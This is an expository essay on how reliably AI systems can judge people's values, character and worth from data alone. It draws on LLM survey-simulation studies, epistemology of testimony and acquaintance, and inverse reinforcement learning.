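# The reliability of AI value judgements about people known only through data

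## What is judged, from what data, and what would count as reliable

AI systems now produce many claims about people based only on data. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the most familiar example, to predict text using billions of sentences, then usually adjust them to follow instructions. Researchers and companies use LLMs to estimate public opinion, describe personalities, and answer surveys in place of particular people. These uses involve value judgements, meaning claims about what people value, what they are like, or what they are worth. Whether anyone should believe these claims depends partly on data and measurement and partly on older philosophical questions about knowledge and worth.

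### Three kinds of value judgement

Suppose a model has read a great deal about nurses but has never dealt with one. A hospital manager asks it what nurses want, whether a particular night-shift nurse is honest, and what that nurse's life is worth. The model can answer all three questions equally fluently, but the ways to show that each answer is wrong are very different.

What nurses want is a question about what people value, and nurses' own answers and behaviour can contradict a model's judgement about it. If the model ranks pay first, there is reason to doubt it when a well-drawn survey finds that most nurses put staffing first, or when nurses keep leaving better-paid wards for better-staffed ones. Pew Research Center regards asking real people about their views as a core point of polling. It has tried out AI-simulated opinion for its own learning but keeps it out of its reporting.

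Whether the night nurse is honest is a question about what a person is like. Her conduct could refute either answer, for example if drug counts never matched on her shifts, or if she had reported a long run of her own mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. Facts about nurses in general are only weak evidence about her. AONL's *Nurses ranked most trusted profession again* describes a Gallup poll from December 2025 in which 75% of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics high or very high. That figure measures the public's opinion of a profession, not the share of nurses who are honest or the probability that this one is. The rating also changes over time and was 89% in 2020, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *For 24th consecutive year, nurses are most trusted profession*, so a model whose data ended that year would overstate even nurses' reputation by 14 points.

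The question about worth has no comparable test. If the manager means how much hospitals spend to save a life, or whose life most people would save first, she is asking what people value, which surveys and budgets can show. If she means how much the nurse's life ought to count, a critic of the answer has to argue, for instance, that it contradicts other judgements the manager accepts or rests on a moral premise she should reject. Experimenters can make a model choose between lives and derive a ranking from its choices, but that ranking only shows how the model chooses.

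### Degrees of contact

Direct contact means observing people or dealing with them first-hand, so that they can answer and correct the judge. It comes in degrees, and at the lowest degree a system has only the record: text, behaviour logs, survey answers and physical traces. An LLM is close to this condition after pre-training, when it learns from a large body of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with what the writer wrote, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next prediction slightly better. Repeating this over billions of sentences gives the model a detailed picture of what people write about a group such as nurses, including what nurses write about themselves.

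Post-training then adjusts the model using human or automated feedback. In a common arrangement, people compare two answers to the same request, and the developer shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This gives the model limited contact with people, because they can now correct it. But the raters, who probably don't include the night nurse, correct answers and rarely tell the model anything about themselves.

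Live conversation gives more information, since she can tell the model it has got her wrong. Being with her in person gives still more, because a colleague on the ward sees how she treats a confused patient at four in the morning, which she may never think to mention.

Today's chat models have been through post-training and talk with people all day, so results about them only approximate the case of no contact. The raters in post-training may have contributed to a good result or caused a bad one, and a bad result they caused is not evidence that the record was too poor.

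In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an LLM interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that set one value or obligation against another, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. Given the uncertainty in the data, the transcripts could have improved GPT-5's score by at most about three percentage points. Yet the same transcripts raised its success at naming a participant's Myers-Briggs personality type, given two guesses, from 33% to 54%.

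An hour of conversation helped GPT-5 judge what a person is like but barely helped it predict what she would choose when her values conflict. There are two reasons not to generalize from this result. First, GPT-5 read the conversations without taking part in them, so it was still judging from a record, though a richer one. Second, for 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues audited, the transcript contained nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, which suggests that the interviewer asked the wrong questions. A conversation focused on decisions might work better.

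### From a person to a judgement

Five steps lead from the nurse to the manager's answer, and an error can enter at any of them.

1. The person. Her priorities may shift with the situation. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic, as Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out. They add that people often hold their values only implicitly, so even a candid nurse may misreport her own.

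2. The record. It may cover the wrong people. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, a framework for research on online traces, separate errors of measurement, where a trace does not mean what the researcher takes it to mean, from errors of representation, where the people who left the traces differ from the people the claim is about. Nurses who post about their work are not a random draw of nurses. (Traces do have one advantage over surveys: the people who leave them usually don't know that anyone is studying them, so they have less reason to tidy up their answers.)

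3. Training. The model may learn what is typical and lose how people differ. Studies have found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, Pew Research Center reports. A test by Kumagae and Kaneko, which *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes, compared whole sets of answers instead of single ones. All six LLMs they tried left some real respondents without any close simulated counterpart. In the main settings the models did worse than a crude procedure that draws each answer separately from the human totals. Training is a likely culprit, though the wording of the request can also narrow what comes out.

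4. The question. Its form can change the answer. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 LLMs questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the order of the answer options. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. The reversal alters nothing in the meaning.

5. The answer. A judgement that a model states may differ from the one at work in its other output. Jung and colleagues also had the models write reference letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism in the questionnaire and still filled its letters for women with words about warmth and community. Across the models, a lower sexism score did not go with less sexist letters; if anything the relation ran the other way.

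Liscio and colleagues divide the inference of what people value into three stages. Identification determines which values matter in a given context. For a new ward roster, these might be pay, safe staffing and predictable hours. Estimation works out how each nurse ranks them, and aggregation combines the rankings into a statement about nurses. Their example is a citizen, Amber, whose inferred values look unlike everyone else's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the others. In each case the investigator has to revisit a different stage, and in their scheme a software agent finds out which by asking Amber.

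Aggregating people's values also requires a choice that more data cannot settle. Suppose nine nurses rate the importance of night-shift pay at 2 out of 10, and a tenth rates it at 10. A rule that minimises the total disagreement gives 2. A rule that minimises the largest disagreement with any one nurse gives 6, a figure that none of them gave. Both are defensible accounts of "what nurses want". Critics also question the estimates of each person's values, arguing that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what someone wants and how rationally she pursues it. Liscio and colleagues conclude that computation on behavioural data is not enough, and that people have to take part by reflecting on their values and discussing them.

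### Two senses of "reliable"

In psychology, the first requirement of a reliable measurement is that asking the same question again gets the same answer. This is called test-retest reliability. To check it in an LLM, the tester reruns the same request under the same settings, then tries rewordings that keep the meaning. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the test is still necessary when the random element in a model's choice of words is turned off, because small numerical differences between runs and unannounced updates can still change the output. Repeatability is separate from validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

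Philosophers use "reliable" in a more demanding sense. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and that a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that he left the required share vague, but it must presumably be well above half. When a belief comes from inference, the premises must also be justified, so sound reasoning from a flawed record does not justify the conclusion.

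A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms heavy is reliable in only one of the two senses. It gives the same figure every time a person steps on it, but anyone who believes that figure is wrong about the person's weight.

The scale still puts people in the right order, and it would get a perfect score on the usual statistic, correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and the square of the number is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Adding five kilograms to everybody's weight does not change the pattern, so the faulty scale's readings have a correlation of exactly 1 with true weight. The scale is excellent for judging who is heavier but useless for judging whether someone weighs 65 kilograms. Philosophers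 call this difficulty the generality problem. The process behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and each description has its own share of true results. "Asking an LLM about people" is far too broad a description to have a useful success rate, since a good record on what nurses want as a group is little evidence that an LLM can judge the honesty of one nurse.

LLMs have produced results that are consistent but wrong, much like the readings of a faulty scale. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) examines American voters simulated with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The simulated voters rated how warmly they felt towards political and social groups, and their ratings clustered tightly around the wrong averages. Treating these ratings as real survey data gave narrow ranges for the true average, which fell inside the range in only 3% of the tasks.

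AI judgements of individual character have a different fault. They can be consistent from run to run but match people's own reports poorly. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews with 555 American adults, most of whom had completed a usable ten-item personality questionnaire in the same session. They ran GPT-4o Mini three times. Agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for agreeableness and 1.00 for conscientiousness, but the model's best correlations with people's own scores on those traits were 0.22 and 0.21. No model they tested had a correlation above 0.27 on any trait, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The errors seem to be stable for each person but to differ from one person to another.

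Noise limits how high a correlation can go, but not enough to explain correlations this weak. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the limit as the square root of the repeatability when the other measurement is perfect, so a repeatability of 0.40 allows a correlation of at most about 0.63. For agreeableness, the repeatability was 0.81, which puts the limit at 0.90, or somewhat lower because the short questionnaire is also noisy. The observed correlation was only 0.22. The model's answers were therefore repeatable but mostly inaccurate, at least if people's reports about themselves are a fair standard. Newer and larger models may well do better, but a high repeatability score would not be evidence that they do.

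Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to Goldman's account. He imagined Norman, a perfectly accurate clairvoyant who has no evidence of his gift, and most readers feel that Norman's beliefs are not justified. A manager who trusts a model without knowing its track record is in a similar position, even if the model is accurate. The model can't supply that track record itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's case of Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes that the tank is full too, and she concludes that the gauge is accurate. A developer makes the same mistake by checking a model's claims about nurses against nurses simulated by that model.

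A model's judgements have to be checked against outside evidence, which can also be wrong. Even a survey of real nurses is open to the errors that *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* catalogues: it can miss part of the population, some of the people it reaches will not take part, others will skip questions, and some recorded answers will be wrong. But researchers can estimate these errors, and a survey can still be used to check claims about what nurses want. The night nurse's conduct over the years can be used in the same way to check claims about her honesty. Nobody has a similar check for claims about the worth of her life. Until someone defends a moral standard, a tester can measure how consistently a model gives the same answer, but not how often that answer is true.

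## Whether knowing people requires meeting them

A manager who checks a model's claims about nurses is checking statements, and a record can hold any number of them. Several philosophers have argued that someone could have every true statement about a person and still not know her. If they are right, a judge who has never met a person lacks something that more data cannot supply. But having it might not make the judge's claims about people more accurate.

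### Acquaintance and description

Bertrand Russell's 1912 chapter *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* drew the distinction that most later writers start from. A person is acquainted with whatever she is directly aware of, without inferring it from anything else. When she looks at a table, she is acquainted with its colour and hardness as they appear to her. She knows the table itself only by description, as the object that causes those appearances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, knowledge by description in Russell's sense often seems to be simply inferential knowledge.

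Russell held that nobody is acquainted with another person's mind, so we know even the people we have met by description. Bismarck's friends saw and heard him and connected what they saw and heard with a mind. Later readers think of him as, say, the first Chancellor of the German Empire, and rely on testimony for the claim that he was an astute diplomat. His friends were closer to acquaintance with him than these readers are. The man in the iron mask is further from acquaintance, since people know many facts about him but not who he was. The longest-lived of men is further still, since people know only what follows from the phrase. On this scale, an AI system that has only nurses' posts is further from acquaintance with the night nurse than her colleagues are, but the difference is one of degree.

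Russell's account gives only limited support to the view that people can be known from records, because he added that we can understand a statement only if we are acquainted with everything it is made of. Readers of history meet this condition for statements about Bismarck's ambitions because they have ambitions of their own. Russell thought that without awareness of our own minds we could not imagine anyone else's. It is unclear what, if anything, a language model is acquainted with.

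### Stump's Mary

Eleonore Stump, a philosopher of religion, made a stronger claim for contact in her book *Wandering in Darkness* (2010). *Theology and the Knowledge of Persons* (Stump, 2021) restates it through an imaginary woman called Mary, whom a mad scientist has kept alone since birth. Mary has the best texts in every science, from physics to sociology, and has read descriptions of faces, but she has never met anyone. Some readers objected that such a person could never have learned to read, and Stump replied that carefully programmed computers could have taught her. Mary is then freed and meets her mother, who loves her deeply.

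1. Before the meeting, Mary has all the information about her mother that expository prose can convey, including the fact that her mother loves her.
2. At the meeting, Mary comes to know something new. She learns what it is like to be loved and, above all, she gets to know her mother.
3. If the new knowledge consisted of statements that expository prose can convey, Mary would have had it already.
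4. So there is knowledge of persons that does not consist of such statements.

Stump traces this knowledge to "second-person experience", in which someone is directly aware of another conscious person as a person.

Stump modelled her Mary on Frank Jackson's, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Jackson's Mary seems to learn something when she first sees red. His knowledge argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains, aims to establish that conscious experience involves non-physical properties. Nobody has to accept that conclusion to worry about machines that judge people. But philosophers have spent four decades arguing over what Jackson's Mary gains, and their answers can be tried on Stump's. (Daniel Dennett's is that she gains nothing, since a scientist who really knew everything would not be surprised.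 That is hard to believe of a daughter meeting her mother, though nobody has reliable intuitions about a person with complete information.)

If Mary gains a fact by meeting her mother, then some facts must be available only to people who meet. Benton's *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations* retells a puzzle, published by Richard Sharvy in 1974, that suggests what such facts might be like. Lucy and Benjamin are in a forest, each secretly watching the other in turn. Lucy learns that Benjamin knows she is there, Benjamin learns that Lucy knows this, and so on without end. Then they come face to face and look each other in the eye, and both learn something simple that entails the whole series, which Benton suggests is "We see each other". A bystander can know that Lucy and Benjamin see each other, and can tell others, but only the two of them can know it as something about "us". The bystander's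 version would serve a hospital manager just as well. If this is the kind of fact that Mary gains, an outsider's description of her mother is no less complete without it.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis proposed that Jackson's Mary gains the abilities to imagine, recognise and remember red, but learns no new fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* summarises this reply, known as the ability hypothesis, and argues against it. Stump's Mary might likewise become able to read her mother's face or tell when her mother is joking. Feldbacher (2012), in *Knowledge by Narratives*, presents Stump's distinction as one between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something.

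Earl Conee objected to the ability hypothesis with the case of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She could picture cherry red at any moment but never has, so Conee concludes that she has the ability without knowing what the colour is like. Whether or not he is right about colour, the ability to read a face matters to a judge because it yields evidence. But a system might acquire some of that ability from recordings, so meeting people may not be the only way to learn it.

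The remaining possibility is that Mary gains a relationship. Benton, in *Epistemology Personalized*, describes three ways of being involved with a person: learning facts about her from others, observing her, and treating her as a "you", which means offering her one's own thoughts or feelings and attending to hers. Only the last can lead to knowing her personally, and only if she responds in kind. Juan and Julia have sat on the same large committee for years and know a good deal about each other, but they don't know each other personally because the two have never spoken. Pen pals know each other personally even if they have never met.

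Benton uses two further cases to distinguish knowing someone personally from having accurate beliefs about them. A biographer might know more facts about her subject than he knew about himself without ever having known him personally. Beatrice has spent a lot of time with Conrad, a conman, and most of what she believes about him is false, but Benton accepts that she still knows him personally. If Benton is right, anyone who wants to know what Conrad is like should ask a biographer with good sources before asking Beatrice.

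Benton also holds that personal knowledge is mutual, so a system could know the night nurse only if she also knew it. He considers someone who has chatted online for weeks and begins to suspect that the other party is an AI bot. If it is a bot, and bots are not persons, there was no person for the user to know. Because personal knowledge must be mutual, the bot would not have known the user either, however many true things it had stored about them.

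Benton does think the relationship can affect what it is reasonable to believe. In his example, Jill and Sam have the same evidence about whether Tom keeps his word, and Tom is late in doing what he promised. Benton argues that Jill can be justified in trusting Tom a while longer just because she knows him personally. This example is less persuasive than the others. Jill will have noticed many small things about Tom that she could not list, and if these support her trust, she had better evidence than Sam from the start. If they don't, her continued trust may be loyal, but knowing Tom doesn't make it more likely to be right.

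Stump thinks records can convey more about people than her thought experiment suggests. She believes that stories can give readers some of the second-person experience they would have had as onlookers. Mary had only expository prose, whereas a language model's training text includes novels, diaries and letters. Stump says that how much a story conveys depends on how skilfully it is told and how well the reader understands stories. Benton denies that reading can be enough, because characters in a novel never answer the reader.

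### Participant and objective attitudes

Contact also changes the judge's attitude. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* starts from the observation that people care a great deal about others' intentions towards them. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, and an injury log would show the same bruise, but I will resent only the contempt.

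Strawson uses "the participant attitude" for the attitude we take when we are involved with another person, which includes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. He contrasts it with the objective attitude, in which we see the other person as something to manage, treat, cure or train. Some excuses, such as "he didn't realise", give us no reason to drop the participant attitude, while others, such as "he's only a child", give us reason to drop it at least in part. Strawson writes that if we view someone wholly objectively, we can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

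A system that has only the record can take at most something like what Strawson calls the objective attitude. He does not claim that this attitude produces false beliefs, and people adopt it towards normal adults as an aid to policy, out of curiosity, or to escape the strain of involvement. But it does change how they treat what the other person says. If a night nurse says that staffing matters more to her than pay, a colleague can accept this or argue with her. A detached observer is more likely to treat the remark as behaviour and look for its cause, perhaps tiredness or a union campaign, which is a mistake whenever she is right about herself. But affection and resentment mislead colleagues in ways that they would not mislead an observer.

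### Historians and witnesses

Historians reach well-supported conclusions about the dead from letters, accounts and court records, and sometimes correct the opinions of people who were there. If judging people required meeting them, nobody today could say that Caligula was cruel. Ordinary knowledge also depends on others, since most people know even their own date of birth only from what others have told them.

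This is good evidence that someone can judge a person without meeting her, but weaker evidence that they can do so without ever having met anyone. A historian who reads a widow's letters has known grief, or at least grieving people, and R. G. Collingwood thought that historians understand past actions by rethinking the agent's thoughts in their own minds. Bismarck's biographer never met Bismarck but has met many other people, whereas an LLM fresh from pre-training has met nobody, which puts it in Mary's position, though with much better sources.

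Data about a person can include what others learned by meeting them. Goldberg (2014) argues in *Interpersonal Epistemic Entitlements* that we are entitled to rely on processes such as perception and memory in other people as well as in ourselves. If so, someone who reads a ward sister's account of the night nurse can rely on what the sister saw. Philosophers disagree about when such reliance is justified.

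Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think that testimony justifies a belief only when the hearer has other grounds for trusting the speaker, such as having checked similar reports against the facts. A traveller who hears that the station is on the left can walk there and look, but a system confined to text can only compare one report with another. Agreement between reports is some evidence that they are true, but only under two conditions, which a simple calculation shows.

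Suppose each witness has a 60% chance of calling the nurse honest if she is, and a 40% chance if she is not. Each report that she is honest then multiplies the odds that she is by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, ten independent reports raise them to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. If nine of the ten witnesses copied the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If each witness were equally likely to call her honest either way, even a million reports would not change the odds. Agreement among independent witnesses therefore strengthens the evidence only if the witnesses already have some credibility. Much of the text online is copied, so counting the pages that agree greatly overstates the number of independent witnesses. A reductionist would therefore want someone with access to the facts to have checked a sample of the reports or of the model's conclusions, which the developer can do for the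 system.

Non-reductionists, from Thomas Reid to C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it, much as she may believe her eyes. On this view, a machine needs no prior proof that its witnesses are honest, but it does need to respond to signs that they are not. Pre-training does not obviously teach this, because the model gets the same credit for predicting the next word of a lie, a satire or an advertisement as of a sworn statement. The model may learn to tell these apart, since they read differently, without learning which to believe.

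A further difficulty comes from Richard Moran's argument that a speaker who tells someone something gives that person her word, and so takes responsibility for its truth. The nurses who complained about their rosters on a forum gave no such assurance to a language model, which is more like an eavesdropper. Eavesdroppers learn plenty of true things, and people are often franker when they don't know who is listening, but eavesdroppers have to work out for themselves which remarks were jokes.

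### Moral testimony

Claims about worth raise a separate problem from claims about what nurses want or what a particular nurse is like. Many people who would take a stranger's word about a train time feel that something is wrong with taking even a well-informed person's word on whether one life counts for more than another.

Robert Hopkins, in *What Is Wrong with Moral Testimony?* (2007), distinguished two possible explanations. Moral testimony may be unable to pass on knowledge, or it may be able to, but some norm forbids us to rely on it. Hopkins thought the second more promising. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), attributed the problem to a lack of understanding. Her character Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, believes a friend who tells her that eating it is wrong. Eleanor may then know that it is wrong, but she cannot explain why or work out what follows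 for a similar case. Hills thinks that acting well requires such understanding.

Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argued that moral experts are hard to identify. A weather forecaster earns trust because anyone can see whether it rained, but we can check a moral adviser only against the moral opinions we already hold.

Defenders of moral testimony reply that people rely on it all the time and often should. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), noted that it is natural to ask a friend for advice when we doubt our own moral judgement. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argued that if deferring makes me less likely to wrong someone, refusing to defer puts that person at risk for the sake of my own moral independence. This seems a good answer to Hopkins and Hills, but it applies only when there is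 reason to think the adviser is more reliable, and McGrath doubts that anyone can establish this. Her objection is especially serious for an AI system, because we lack even the evidence we have about a wise friend, which is some idea of how they have lived.

A model may seem to meet Hills's demand for understanding. She describes understanding partly as the ability to explain a moral claim in one's own words and to draw conclusions in new cases, and LLMs do both fluently. Someone who denies that LLMs understand must think they produce the words without grasping what they mean.

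### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the visible or audible marks of language, from meaning, the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that because intentions are usually about something outside language, a system that has only ever received form cannot learn that relation.

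Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and joined by an undersea telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. This works for small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus can only send back the sort of praise B used to send. When a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to send. They conclude that the octopus never understood the messages and that A had been supplying the meaning of its replies.

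The bear example is weaker evidence than it once was. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got irrelevant continuations. Later models give sensible advice, though they trained on most of what people have written about bears, while the octopus had only two people's conversations. Bender and Koller can still argue that a sensible answer does not prove understanding. If so, the octopus's failure does not prove a lack of understanding either, and their argument depends on their definition of meaning.

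Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected that definition in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other concepts, which text can reveal. This is more plausible for "promise" or "fair" than for "red", but text conveys relations between colours too. Jackson's Mary would have known from her books that orange lies between red and yellow. Abdou and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), compared how text-only models internally represent colour words with a map of how similar the colours look to people, and found a significant match. Patel and Pavlick, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), found that the largest model they tested could learn to link words to positions or colours from a few examples and extend the link to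 related words. These results suggest that once a model has learned from text how concepts relate, a little contact with what they refer to could teach it much more.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) approaches the question through the philosophy of language. On a widely held view, a name refers to someone because of the history that links its uses to that person. A student who has picked up the name "Peano" and believes only false things about him still refers to Peano. In the same way, a model's words might inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. The model's claims about nurses would then refer to actual nurses, but they could still be false.

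The premise of the argument has also weakened. Leading chat models now learn from images as well as text and have some contact with people, so a system restricted to form is no longer the usual case. But the dispute continues. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer still takes seriously, among other kinds of AI, one that imitates people well enough to be very effective but understands little, as an occasional odd mistake reveals.

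### Judging by another being's concepts

Conitzer writes mainly about a future AI far more intelligent than people. To show what serving us might be like for it, he imagines humans who serve ants. They succeed only if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than caring for them as humans see fit. In a series of invented memoirs, each way of arranging this goes wrong. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up farms to breed more anteaters. Humans who are allowed only to pass on information can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies.

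In the last memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if the ants understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the ants and debates rival methods of interpretation. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants able to understand the offer would be very different from real ants. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be its own idea of what is good for them.

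These humans live among the ants and watch them closely, but they lack the shared concepts needed to ask the ants a question and understand the reply. Present-day language models are better placed to understand nurses, because their training text is full of nurses' own words about what matters to them. A system could still make the Council's mistake. If it finds that nurses want "autonomy" because that is a heading in the research literature, it may have replaced what they would say with something easier to count, although nurses, unlike the ants, can object.

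### What contact adds to accuracy

A judge can be right about someone without knowing her personally, but contact has some effects that directly influence whether a judgement is true.

- Asking. A record contains answers to questions that other people thought of. Someone talking to the nurse can ask the question that would decide between two explanations of what she did. A reader of transcripts, such as GPT-5 in the test by Su and colleagues, cannot go back for what is missing. Asking works only if the questions are good. Dana, Dawes and Peterson, in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), had students predict other students' grades, and they did worse after a free-form interview than with the background information alone. Some of the people they interviewed were choosing answers at random, and the interviewers still felt that they had learned something.

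- Being corrected. The nurse can tell the judge that she was joking, or that "flexible hours" on her ward means being sent home unpaid. Contact can also wear down a prejudice. Benton cites Miranda Fricker's observation that an accent or a skin colour which at first lowers a speaker's credibility often stops mattering as the listener gets used to her. He adds that this is not dependable, since people can know many members of a group and stay prejudiced against it. A correction may also change its subject, because someone who has to explain what she values sometimes changes her mind about it.

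- Seeing what nobody writes down. Nurses on a ward know whom the others turn to when a patient is deteriorating and who goes quiet when the consultant walks in. Hardly anyone records such things, either because they are too familiar to notice or because writing them down would cause trouble. Cameras and sensors could capture some of them, at a considerable price in privacy, and a richer record would then take over part of the work of contact. It could not answer a question or object to a mistake.

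## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people value

Suppose cameras and sensors recorded everything a night nurse did for years, at work and at home. A system with that record might learn to predict what she will do next. But people often fail to do what they want to do, so to infer her wants from her behaviour, the system would also need assumptions that no recording contains.

### Inferring wants from choices

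Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money shows that she prefers apples. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies a similar idea to long sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each situation or action, and a machine learns a policy that earns a high total score. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In IRL, the machine starts with somebody's policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

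Engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to teach machines a skill, such as flying a model helicopter. If the helicopter flies well, it doesn't matter whether the inferred reward function matches what the human pilot had in mind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is mainly about using IRL to learn what a person wants, and for that purpose the match is essential.

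An IRL system needs a model of how wants turn into actions. According to Skalse and Abate, most researchers use one of three:

- Optimal choice. The person always takes the best available action.
- Boltzmann rationality. The person usually takes the better action. The probability that she takes action a is exp(βQ(a)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all her options. Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a and then acts as well as possible, and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If one option is worth 2 and the other 1, she takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and over 99% of the time when β is 5.
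- Maximum causal entropy. The person trades some reward for behaviour that is less rigid, which steers her away from plans that a single slip would ruin. She might take a slow direct train instead of a faster route with tight connections.

In the first model, people never make mistakes, and in the other two, they make them more or less at random. But real mistakes often follow a pattern. If someone who wants healthy teeth puts off going to the dentist every week, a system that assumes her mistakes are random will eventually conclude that she doesn't mind having bad teeth.

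### Planners and reward functions

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They describe a person as a pair, (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, the process that turns the reward function into a policy, π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes her skill, forgetfulness and all her biases. The observer sees π and wants to know R.

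Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and exactly how her environment works, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Whatever reward function the observer proposes, there is a planner (a way of turning reward functions into policies) that ignores it and always produces the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts alone do not settle what ought to be.

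An assistant that acts on a guess about R could therefore do a lot of harm. The usual measure is regret, which is how much less the assistant's policy achieves than the best policy would have, judged by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' theorem that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

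If an assistant knows only how a person behaves, any policy it chooses could have at least half the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy. Suppose policies score from 0 to 10 on the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and the assistant chooses one that scores 6. The person's behaviour fits both this reward function and its exact opposite. If this reward function is the true one, the assistant's regret is 4. If the opposite is true, the worst policy becomes the best and the regret is 6. The two regrets add up to 10 whichever policy the assistant chooses, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that guesses usually turn out this badly.

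### Three readings of a dieter

Nora tells her friends that she is dieting. She eats salad for lunch and a bar of chocolate every night. Most people would say that she wants to lose weight but gives in when she is tired. This explanation pairs a goal with a way of acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other kinds of pair, which they call degenerate, and each fits her behaviour perfectly.

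1. An indifferent planner with a reward function of zero. Nora wants nothing at all. Her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted, and she eats chocolate at night simply because that is what she does at night.

2. A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does. In each situation, the action that Nora actually takes earns 1 and every other action earns 0, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward. She wants salad at lunch, chocolate at night, and to tell her friends that she is dieting. She has no further wish to lose weight, and she never makes a mistake.

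3. The same pair with both signs reversed. Whatever Nora does earns −1, anything else earns 0, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward. She dislikes the salad, the chocolate and the conversations with her friends, and every choice she makes is a mistake.

These readings would lead an assistant to treat her very differently. On the first, it has no reason to do anything for her. On the second, it should keep the cupboard stocked with chocolate. On the third, it should take away the chocolate, which she might appreciate, but also take away her salad and stop her going to work.

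Nora's statement that she is dieting is not enough to establish what she values, because speech is also behaviour. Under the indifferent planner she would say it whatever she valued, and under the greedy planner she says it because she enjoys saying it.

If an observer reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner in the ordinary reading, the result also predicts everything Nora does. Under this new reading, she wants to gain weight and is bad at it in exactly the ways she was good at losing it under the ordinary one, so eating the salad is a lapse and eating the chocolate is a success.

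### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule favours the degenerate readings of Nora, even though they look contrived.

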